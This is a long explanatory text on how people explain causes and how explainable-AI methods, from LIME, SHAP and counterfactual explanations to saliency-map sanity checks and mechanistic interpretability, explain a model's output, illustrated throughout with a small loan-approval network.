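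People choose from such lists in fairly regular ways, and they favour abnormal causes. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded in 1986 without oxygen in the air, but people cite its faulty seals, because oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are rare. In the crash story, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told some participants that the victim, Mr Jones, had taken an unusual route home, and others that he had left work early. When asked to complete a sentence beginning "if only", participants tended to undo whichever departure from routine their version contained. People also favour deliberate actions. When four things made a man late home, most participants picked his decision to stop at a bar.

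Blame also affects which cause people choose. In a study by Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann, a professor and an administrative assistant each took a pen from a cupboard, leaving the cupboard empty, but only assistants were allowed to take pens. Participants rated the professor's action as more than three times as strong a cause as the assistant's.

A loan officer explaining the refusal of applicant 000 might therefore cite the missing income if nearly all the other applicants had jobs, or the repayment history if missed payments seemed more blameworthy than unemployment. The network's eleven numbers don't represent how common jobs are among applicants or how blameworthy missed payments seem.

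Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility that does not depend on what is normal or blameworthy. A factor's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other things that would have to change before that factor alone decided the outcome. A steady income alone would not get applicant 000 approved. If we first lower the applicant's debt, income becomes decisive, so N = 1 and the missing income has a responsibility of 1/2. Debt and history also score 1/2, because each becomes decisive once the applicant has a steady income. In a game where teams counted triangles, this measure predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than two rival models did. The three factors tie for applicant 000, so anyone who wants to name one cause would need another basis for choosing it.

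### Causes more than probabilities

Miller sums up another finding as "Probabilities probably don't matter". He means that citing a statistic seldom satisfies anyone, though truth and likelihood do matter. A student who asks why they got 50 per cent in an exam won't be content to hear that most students got about 50 per cent. Giving a cause of the low marks would be better, and giving a cause of this student's mark would be better still.

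People don't always choose the most probable explanation. Tania Lombrozo gave participants a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Many chose the single disease even when the base rates made the combination more likely, and they switched only when the combination was much more likely. In another study, participants explaining why Fred went to a restaurant rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "Fred was hungry". That can't be correct, because whenever the first is true, the second is true as well.

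*Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (Tesic and Hahn, 2020) examines how people explain a calculation with probabilities. A *Bayesian network* is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for each variable's values given the values of the variables that point to it. When a user enters an observation, the program updates the other probabilities. Three experts, one each from computer science, cognitive psychology and philosophy, entered observations into four well-known networks and explained why a given probability had risen, fallen or stayed the same. They gave 83 of a possible 105 answers.

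In one network about a wet lawn, the probability that it rained starts at 20 per cent. It rises to 32.26 per cent if the grass is wet, but falls to 10.77 per cent if the wall is wet too. One expert cited these figures and then explained them in terms of causes. A wet wall makes it much more likely that the sprinkler was on, and the sprinkler accounts for the wet grass, so there is less reason to think it rained. The experts also reasoned about what would have happened otherwise, noting for example that rain would probably have left the wall dry.

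Another network used only letters. C has a probability of 0.75 if A and B are both true or both false, and 0.25 if one is true and the other false. An observer learns that A is true, while B remains an even bet. The probability of C is then

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5,

which is what it was before. One expert wrote that the two possibilities for B cancel out, another compared conditional probabilities in symbols, and a third worked through the cases. All three were describing the same thing, but they used less causal language than with the networks about gardens, cars and chest disease.

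The three experts are a small sample, and they were explaining a program's inferences rather than their own. They also already knew the networks, so most people would find the task harder. Bayesian networks have a reputation for transparency, but *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have trouble understanding them and that verbal and visual explanations helped.

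The cause people cite for an outcome usually makes it more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Smoking explains a case of lung cancer even though many smokers never develop the disease. People rarely include numbers in their explanations, and their judgements of which explanation is best often depart from the rules of probability. The loan network differs from the smoking case because its weights determine every decision, and {S=0} guarantees the refusal.

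### Reasons people give for their own choices

Listeners tend to assume that people explaining their own judgements have inside knowledge. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published what became the standard evidence against this assumption. Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, so sensible reasons such as knit, sheerness or weave could not explain a preference. People nonetheless preferred the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played any part.

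Nisbett and Wilson came to study position by accident, while trying without success to influence people's choices with smells. They admitted that they were no better at predicting what would influence their subjects than the subjects were at reporting it.

They also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. If someone got stuck, he wandered past and set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When questioned persistently about how they got the idea, slightly less than a third mentioned that Maier had swung the cord. Maier first gave some people a hint he had found to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the other one had helped.

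Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to it, not by remembering how they reached it. If so, an outsider should be able to give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant. The researchers varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant in four respects and reported how each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own ratings. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

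| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| liking | .89 | −.31 |
| sympathy for clients | .84 | .14 |
| flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everybody knows what is supposed to count, but the outsiders were just as accurate (.98). On the other ratings, both groups made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore set a strict test, counting an accurate report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess could be.

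In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. They sometimes cited a feature that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been the reason for their original choice.

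Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out step by step how a device works, participants rated their original understanding lower. This is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which Hahn and Tešić call rather pervasive. They add that people often find the explanations they do manage to produce more convincing than they should.

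Expert physicians often could not tell Clancey why the rules they followed were correct. When they did offer reasons, they were so slow and tentative that he did not think they were reporting steps they had consciously gone through. Their difficulty differs from that of the stocking shoppers, who were wrong about what had influenced them, because a physician who cannot justify a rule may still know that they used it.

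### How much the experiments prove

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the reliability of a verbal report depends on how the investigator obtains it. People who think aloud while they work on a problem can report what they are attending to, because it is still in short-term memory. Reports become less reliable when the investigator asks afterwards, asks for reasons, or asks about something the person never attended to. All three conditions applied to the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study. Nisbett and Wilson had already granted that people might do better if interrupted in the middle of a judgement and coached in introspection, though they considered such procedures remote from ordinary life. Even a shopper who had thought aloud might have truthfully said "this pair feels smoother" without knowing that position was affecting the comparison.

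Other critics questioned the design and the statistics. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each subject usually saw only one version of the materials, so could not have known how another version would have affected them. Group results are also weak evidence about any one person. If position had no influence, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would still have chosen the rightmost pair, and some of those who did choose it may have been right to deny that position mattered. The same problem affects another of the 1977 studies, in which students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and then had to name a detergent. Such cues raised the share of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent on average. So about half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, and a student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have had the right explanation.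 Each correlation in the job-applicant study is fragile because it compares averages for just five facts.

Nisbett and Wilson themselves conceded that the factor they manipulated may often have been a necessary but not sufficient cause, so subjects could be right that something else mattered more. These objections weaken the estimate of how often people are wrong. They apply less to choice blindness experiments, where the experimenter knows which face each participant picked in every round.

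*Telling Just What We Know* (December 2025), a philosophical reassessment of the stocking case, questions whether the shoppers were introspecting on the relevant thing. It argues that sceptical readings of the study commit two fallacies. The first is to treat the psychological causes of a decision process as the target of introspection, when the proper target is the process itself. The second is to equate introspection with reasoning or with looking back on a decision. A shopper may have had accurate access to the experience of comparing and deciding without knowing what made them favour the stockings on the right.

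That may well be a sound defence of introspection, but the shoppers' explanations still fail. Someone who asks why a shopper chose the fourth pair wants to know why the shopper chose it over the others. Since the stockings were identical, a large part of the answer is the tendency to choose items on the right.

### A rule trace beside a human answer

MYCIN usually replied with a single rule, and people usually name one or two causes, so both answers are incomplete. However, a doctor could keep typing WHY and HOW until they had seen the stored rules and answers behind MYCIN's conclusion. A stocking shopper asked further questions would probably give more plausible reasons but still not mention the stockings' position.

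People also express certainty differently from MYCIN. Anyone could recompute MYCIN's certainty factors from its rules and the doctor's answers, whereas people tend to say "probably" or just sound sure. Their confidence may not reflect how good the explanation is, since Hahn and Tešić report that merely explaining a claim raises people's confidence in it.

The clearest advantage of a trace is its link to the actual process. It would easily pass Nisbett and Wilson's test, because an observer who knew only the patient's symptoms and MYCIN's conclusion could not have guessed that the program had used Rule 037 with a strength of .8. Human explanations can be accurate too, as the ratings of intelligence show, but the readers in that experiment were accurate because they held a correct general theory, which the outsiders shared.

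People do much better at fitting an answer to the listener. MYCIN interpreted WHY in only one way, so a doctor who was puzzled about something else got the same reply. Similarly, the loan network's arithmetic gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 0 whether applicant 000 is thinking of a neighbour at 101 or one at 110. A loan officer who knew which neighbour the applicant meant would go straight to the relevant facts. A program could also find those facts by comparing two rows of the table, and its answer would be true of the network, but it would first have to identify the neighbour. According to Miller, people are good at working that out from wording and tone, often without asking.

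## Explanation as dependence on the input

Many XAI methods explain a model's output by showing how it depends on the input. They change the input and record the resulting output, without looking inside the model. Comparing two rows of the loan table works the same way, since it doesn't require looking at the model's weights.

Woodward (1997) gives this idea a philosophical basis, holding that to explain something is to trace what it depends on, and so to know how it would have differed if other things had been different. People must in principle be able to use the dependence to change the outcome, and it must stay stable while other things vary. Suppose a plant grows taller by about the same amount for each extra litre of water. This relationship is far too rough to be a law of nature, but it helps explain the plant's height because we can use it to estimate how tall the plant would have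 been with more or less water.

This account also avoids a problem with explanation by derivation. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, recall an old example about a flagpole. The pole's height and the angle of the sun entail the length of its shadow, but the shadow and the angle equally entail the height, and the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is tall. Intervening distinguishes the two cases, because making the pole taller lengthens its shadow, while the pole stays the same height when its shadow lengthens towards evening. If a program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, however, its output does depend on the shadow. An explanation of that output therefore has to cite the shadow, even though the shadow doesn't cause the pole's height.

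Under this account, a rule explains a model's output if it gives the actual output for the actual input and correctly gives a different output for at least one changed input. The rule may be approximate, and it is better the more changed inputs it gets right. One rule, which mentions no hidden units, matches the loan network's output for all eight applicants: the lender approves anyone who has a steady income and also has low debt or a clean history.

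Nobody has a complete rule for how the output of a network with thousands of inputs depends on those inputs, so practical methods supply parts of one. Strictly speaking, a part is not an explanation, because it leaves people to guess the rest of the rule. For example, "With a higher income you would have got the loan" is helpful mainly because the rule behind it is easy to guess.

### A simple stand-in near the input

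Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME fits a simple model, called a *surrogate*, to the behaviour of the complicated model around one input. For a text classifier it works as follows:

1. Delete random words from the text, and repeat this thousands of times.
2. Run the classifier on each altered text.
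3. Give more weight to the altered texts that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's outputs from the presence or absence of a few words.

The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the model, the sum runs over the altered inputs z, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

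For the loan network we can use all eight applicants instead of random samples. Let applicant 000 have a weight of 1, and halve the weight for every answer that differs. If refusal counts as 1 and approval as 0, the best linear fit is

refusal ≈ 1.15 − 0.56 S − 0.22 L − 0.22 H.

The formula correctly shows that income matters most and that debt and history matter equally. But it gives 1.15 for applicant 000, where the network's output is 1, and 0.59 for applicant 100, whom the lender refuses. A linear formula cannot express that income helps only in combination with something else. Narrowing the neighbourhood to applicants who differ in one answer makes matters worse, because the lender refuses all of them and every coefficient is zero. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input. They suggested measuring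 how well the surrogate fits and reporting that to the user.

They also tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. Some of their classifiers of book and DVD reviews used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. LIME also exposed a fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, 99 per cent of them in the atheism group.

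In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. Only 3 still did after LIME highlighted the snow. LIME was well suited to revealing this fault because it works by hiding patches of a picture, and snow fills a patch. The researchers point out that LIME could not explain a classifier that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, since the tint is not confined to any one patch.

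### Dividing the output among the inputs

LIME's weighting is a matter of choice. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) looked for a more principled answer in game theory. Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide a payoff among players who earn it together. Their method, SHAP, treats the inputs as the players and the difference between the model's actual output and a reference output as the payoff. Each input's share is its *attribution*.

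Let the reference be applicant 111, who has all three favourable answers. We turn 111 into 000 one answer at a time and credit the refusal to whichever change brings it about. Three answers can change in six orders:

| Order of changes | Applicants along the way | Change that brings refusal |
|---|---|---|
| S, L, H | 111, 011, 001, 000 | S |
| S, H, L | 111, 011, 010, 000 | S |
| L, S, H | 111, 101, 001, 000 | S |
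| L, H, S | 111, 101, 100, 000 | H |
| H, S, L | 111, 110, 010, 000 | S |
| H, L, S | 111, 110, 100, 000 | L |

The missing income brings about the refusal in four of the six orders, so S gets 2/3. L and H get 1/6 each.

With n inputs, let v(A) be the output when the inputs in the set A have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The attribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ],

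where the sum runs over all sets A that do not contain i. The second bracket is the difference i makes when it joins A, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of A come before i. For S, these shares are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for {L}, 1/6 for {H} and 1/3 for {L, H}. S makes a difference of 1 in the first three cases and none in the last, which again gives 2/3.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties:

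- *Local accuracy*: the contributions and the reference output add up to the model's actual output. LIME's 1.15 for applicant 000 violates this.
- *Missingness*: an input that is absent gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that an input makes at least as much difference in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

They also showed that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values with one particular weighting. In the loan network, that weighting makes the surrogate match the network exactly on applicants 000 and 111, and gives the other six equal weight.

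The proof does not specify what it means for an input to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the version used above the "single-reference value". Lundberg and Lee instead average the output over values that the absent inputs might take, and a different choice can change the numbers. The numbers also depend on which output we divide among the inputs. The missing income accounts for two-thirds of the change of decision, but half of the fall in h1 + h2 from 2 to 0.

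Exact Shapley values quickly become hard to compute, because each additional input doubles the number of input sets. Thirty inputs form more than a billion sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

### The smallest change that would have altered the decision

A borrower may have little use for a list of fractions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a similar case that would have gone the other way. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that it would have offered one if they had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had European data protection law in mind, and considered it an advantage that such an explanation does not require describing the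 model's internal logic.

A program can find a counterfactual by searching for a changed input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the actual input x and the changed one. The first term penalises the wrong output and the second penalises large changes. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. It can use the same algorithms that train neural networks, except that the weights stay fixed and the input moves.

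We can do the search for applicant 000 by hand:

| Answers changed | New applicant | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| S | 100 | refused |
| L | 010 | refused |
| H | 001 | refused |
| S and L | 110 | approved |
| S and H | 101 | approved |
| L and H | 011 | refused |

No single change would reverse the refusal. The two smallest counterfactuals are a steady income with low debt and a steady income with a clean history. Each changes at least one fact in both sufficient reasons for the refusal. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the nearest one is not always the most helpful. Applicant 000, for example, may be able to pay off a debt but cannot undo a missed payment.

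The measure of distance strongly affects the results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which was coded as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search proposed raising one student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so even an absurd change in them counted as small.

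Adding up the absolute changes, after dividing each by how much that input typically varies in the data, gave sensible answers. This measure also tends to leave most inputs unchanged. One student's counterfactual changed only the exam score, to 34.0. For both black students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that race was irrelevant, since another counterfactual might change it. Applicant 000's first counterfactual, for instance, doesn't mention repayment history, but the second one does.

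A counterfactual can be true of the model and still be poor advice. The search treats inputs as independent, but finding steady work may lead a borrower to pay off debts. Wachter and colleagues left such links out because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. Editing an application and rerunning the program intervenes on the program, but not on the borrower's life. Schuster and Boge similarly argue that SHAP's altered inputs do not generally establish causal relations for the user, though they can suggest possible causes to test. Images pose a further problem because the search often finds changes too small for people to see, which result in pictures that no camera would take.

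### When the largest attribution changes nothing

The missing income has by far the largest attribution for applicant 000, at 2/3, yet a steady income alone would not get the loan. The attribution is correct, but it averages the effect of losing the income over the possible orders of changing the inputs from 111 to 000. The applicant wants to know what a change from 000 would do. So changing only the input with the largest attribution may not change the result.

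Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods, such as SHAP, that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. For reasonably rich classes of models, including typical neural networks, attributions from these methods are not guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise or lower the output.

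Suppose a model's score depends only on age, is the same at 60 as at the reference age of 30, and drops steeply after 60. For a 60-year-old, completeness requires age to have an attribution of zero, even though the score would be lower at 61. Bilodeau and colleagues found that a team studying clinical trials had mistakenly taken Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' measured survival.

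The theorem concerns the worst case among many possible models, so it doesn't show that attributions are usually misleading. They are reliable for linear models, for example. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average across models, including in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many changed inputs, which for the loan network means reading the table.

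### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

For images, software usually displays attributions as a *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the pixels or regions that mattered most. The simplest map shows the gradient, or how much a very slight change in each pixel would change the output. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values while calculating the gradient, which gives cleaner pictures. *Integrated Gradients* adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the actual image. *Grad-CAM* uses a late layer of the network and highlights larger regions. Although these methods use the network's weights, they explain the output in terms of the input.

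Saliency maps were popular in 2018 partly because they looked convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested them without relying on their appearance. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. If a map shows how the network's output depends on the pixels, it should change when the network loses what it has learned.

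The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, barely changed even when no learned weights were left. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and guided backpropagation still highlighted the digits in plausible places. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a network.

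Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the similar maps were partly due to the images used. If a picture contains a single object in the centre, a random network may respond to that object too, so similar maps do not necessarily show a flaw in the method. They built tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random one, so it passed the test. The plain gradient also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld suspected that the test was too weak to choose between methods.

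Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also criticised the scoring. A map of random noise scores extremely well because it resembles no other map. Randomising only the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later ones cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In the paper's occlusion test, which blurs the highest-ranked regions and measures how far the output falls, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

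The two replies dispute which methods fail the test and whether it can rank the others, but they do not dispute that a map must depend on the network to explain its output. Researchers still use the test with adjustments. For example, *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to a range of attribution methods but omits one common similarity measure, citing Binder and colleagues.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using random networks more broadly, by running every interpretability method on a randomised copy of the network as well and checking whether the findings on the trained network exceed those on the copy. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond.

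### Evaluations since 2025

Many evaluations now use a deletion test, in which researchers remove the parts of an input that a method ranks highest and check whether the output changes faster than when they remove parts at random. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports that, across 30 series drawn at random from 174,685, masking inputs in the order of their attributions degraded the forecasts far faster than random masking. Random order is a weak baseline, so this result shows that the rankings contain real information, but not that they are accurate throughout.

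The result can also depend on what "remove" means. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. Their score tracks the network's confidence as regions disappear, and a lower score is better:

| How the test removes regions | Random order | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| paints them black | 0.355 | 0.347 |
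| makes the network ignore them | 0.512 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM was hardly better than chance with black patches but much better with the other procedure. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches are so unlike real scans that they disrupt the network wherever they are placed. The study covers one dataset and a network that was right in only 57 per cent of the test cases, so its ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. The effect of the removal procedure is a more general concern, because LIME and SHAP also rely on inputs with parts missing.

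### Large language models

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search need only inputs and outputs, so in principle they also work on a chatbot whose weights are secret. They work best when the answer is limited to a few options. If a lender asks a language model to reply "approve" or "refuse", the probability of "refuse" can be treated like any other classifier's output, and someone can change the income in the application and see whether that probability changes.

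Longer answers are harder to explain because the method needs a number to explain, and it is unclear whether that should be the probability of one word, of the whole text, or of any text with the same meaning. A prompt of 1,000 words also has about 10^301 subsets of words, so a method must sample a tiny fraction of them or treat whole sentences as single inputs. Deleting a word can make the prompt ungrammatical or, if the word is "not", reverse its meaning. Counterfactuals need a measure of distance between prompts, and counting changed words is a poor one because changing a single word can change the meaning so much.

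Some researchers apply attribution to a language model's internal features instead of the words in its input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into more interpretable parts. It compared each feature's SHAP value with the effect of altering that feature directly. The SHAP values correlated moderately with the size of the effect (about 0.26 to 0.28) but did not reliably indicate its direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier trained on the features did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

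## Explanation as the mechanism inside the network

Sufficient reasons, attributions and counterfactuals all depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs, so they would be the same for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Some researchers think these explanations leave out the most important part, how the network got from the application to the refusal. In their view, the explanation of an output is its *mechanism*, meaning the parts inside the network and the causal steps between them that produced it.

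The idea of a mechanism comes from the philosophy of science. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. The heart's chambers and valves, for example, are parts of the mechanism that moves blood around the body. A doctor who knows this mechanism, and not just a regularity such as the pulse rising with exercise, has some idea of what to repair when it fails. Mechanisms can contain further mechanisms. The firing of a nerve cell may be a single step in an account of a reflex, but it has its own mechanism, in which channels in the cell's membrane open and close. Williams and colleagues stress that no level is more truly the mechanism than any other.

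### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Researchers who look for mechanisms in neural networks call their field *mechanistic interpretability*. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation concerns the neural network alone. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and a model-level explanation accounts for those probabilities. A chatbot is a larger system that repeatedly picks a token using those probabilities and may also search the web or run other programs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a model-level explanation may not be enough to explain the behaviour of a complicated system, such as one in which several models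 interact.

An *ontic* explanation refers to things that exist in the network. Its opposite, an *epistemic* explanation, helps someone predict or make sense of the model but may refer to things that don't exist there. LIME's linear formula for the loan network is epistemic because nothing in the network corresponds to its 1.15 or −0.56.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation follows the process from input to output without unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with explanations that cite a correlation (ice cream sales rise with the temperature), a purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) or a general law.

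An explanation is *falsifiable*, in the usual sense from the philosophy of science, if an experiment could show it to be wrong. The explanation "h1 detects a steady income together with low debt" is falsifiable because it predicts h1's value for all eight applicants, and one wrong prediction would refute it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can fit a model. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. Compare two descriptions of the loan network:

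- The lender approves anyone who has a steady income and also has low debt or a clean history.
- The lender approves anyone who has a steady income and low debt, or a steady income and a clean history.

The two are logically equivalent and give the right decision for every applicant. But only the second is explanatorily faithful, because h1 and h2 compute exactly its two conditions, while no unit in the network computes "low debt or a clean history".

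### Patching the loan network

A unit's *activation* is the value it passes on. In *activation patching*, researchers run a network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and let the computation continue. If the output changes, the copied activation makes a causal difference to it. This applies Woodward's test of dependence to the network's parts instead of its inputs.

For applicant 000, both hidden units are 0. We can copy values from the runs of two approved applicants:

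| Value copied into the run of 000 | h1 + h2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | refused |
| h1 = 1 from applicant 110 | 1 | approved |
| h2 = 0 from applicant 110 | 0 | refused |
| h2 = 1 from applicant 101 | 1 | approved |

Copying h1 from the run of applicant 110 turns the refusal into an approval. Copying h2 from that run changes nothing, since h2 is 0 in both runs. So h1 accounts for the whole difference between the two decisions. Patching gives contrastive explanations, with the second run as the foil. So h2 is still relevant to the refusal, because it is the unit that matters when the foil is applicant 101.

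One internal change reverses the refusal, but the applicant would have to change two answers to reverse it. Patching is therefore a poor source of advice for applicants, though it does show where in the network a change would reverse the decision.

Researchers also *ablate* units, which means replacing an activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Ablation can mislead when units are redundant. For applicant 111, the hidden units h1 and h2 are both 1, and their sum is 2. If we set only one of them to zero, the lender still approves the loan, but if we set both to zero, it refuses. Someone who ablated the units one at a time might conclude that neither contributed to the approval.

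Patching can also help establish what a unit represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the activation must carry information about a property. h1 does, because it is 1 exactly when an applicant has both a steady income and low debt. Second, the network must use that information, and setting h1 to zero turns applicant 110's approval into a refusal. Third, the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. Copying h1 = 1 into applicant 000's run makes this happen, because the network then treats the applicant as having a steady income and low debt.

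### Causal abstraction

A large network has too many units to describe individually, so researchers propose a simple algorithm and test whether the network implements it. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if its variables match the network's internal states both on ordinary runs and when someone intervenes. Williams and colleagues credit the framework to Geiger and co-workers, and see it as a formal version of the idea that one network can be usefully described at several levels.

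The test extends patching. Suppose the proposed algorithm for the loan network has two variables:

P = "steady income and low debt"

Q = "steady income and a clean history"

The algorithm approves the loan if P or Q is true. We match P with h1 and Q with h2. For any two applicants, we copy P from the algorithm's run on the second applicant into its run on the first, and do the same with h1 in the network. The algorithm and the network should then reach the same decision, and they do for all 8 × 8 = 64 ordered pairs of applicants. They also agree when we copy Q and h2, or both variables at once.

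Another algorithm first computes R = "low debt or a clean history", then approves if R is true and the applicant has a steady income. It gives the right decision for all eight applicants, but it fails the test. Applicant 010 has low debt, so R is true. If we copy that value of R into the algorithm's run on applicant 100, who has a steady income, the algorithm approves. In the network, both hidden units are 0 for both applicants, so copying either or both of them doesn't change the refusal. The hidden units therefore cannot represent R.

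When a network has many inputs, there are far too many pairs of inputs to check, so researchers test a sample. If the proposed algorithm passes, that is evidence for it, though other algorithms might pass as well.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Language models are much harder to study in this way because nobody knows in advance which parts to copy. They consist mainly of *attention layers*, which move information between token positions, and *MLP layers*, which process the information at each position using hidden units called *neurons*. Both kinds of layer read from a running total called the *residual stream* and add their results to it.

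In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data, and the output would be the same either way.

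The researchers looked for the answer as follows:

1. They trained a *replacement model*, in which 30 million learned units called *features* take over the work of the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time. Many respond to something recognisable, which the researchers identified by reading texts that activate the feature.
2. They ran the prompt and added correction terms, called *error nodes*, to make up the difference between the replacement model and Claude.
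3. They calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the output. The result is an *attribution graph*. The value of each link is the earlier feature's activation times the weight connecting the two, and the links into a feature add up to its total input, much as S, L and −1 add up to the input of h1.
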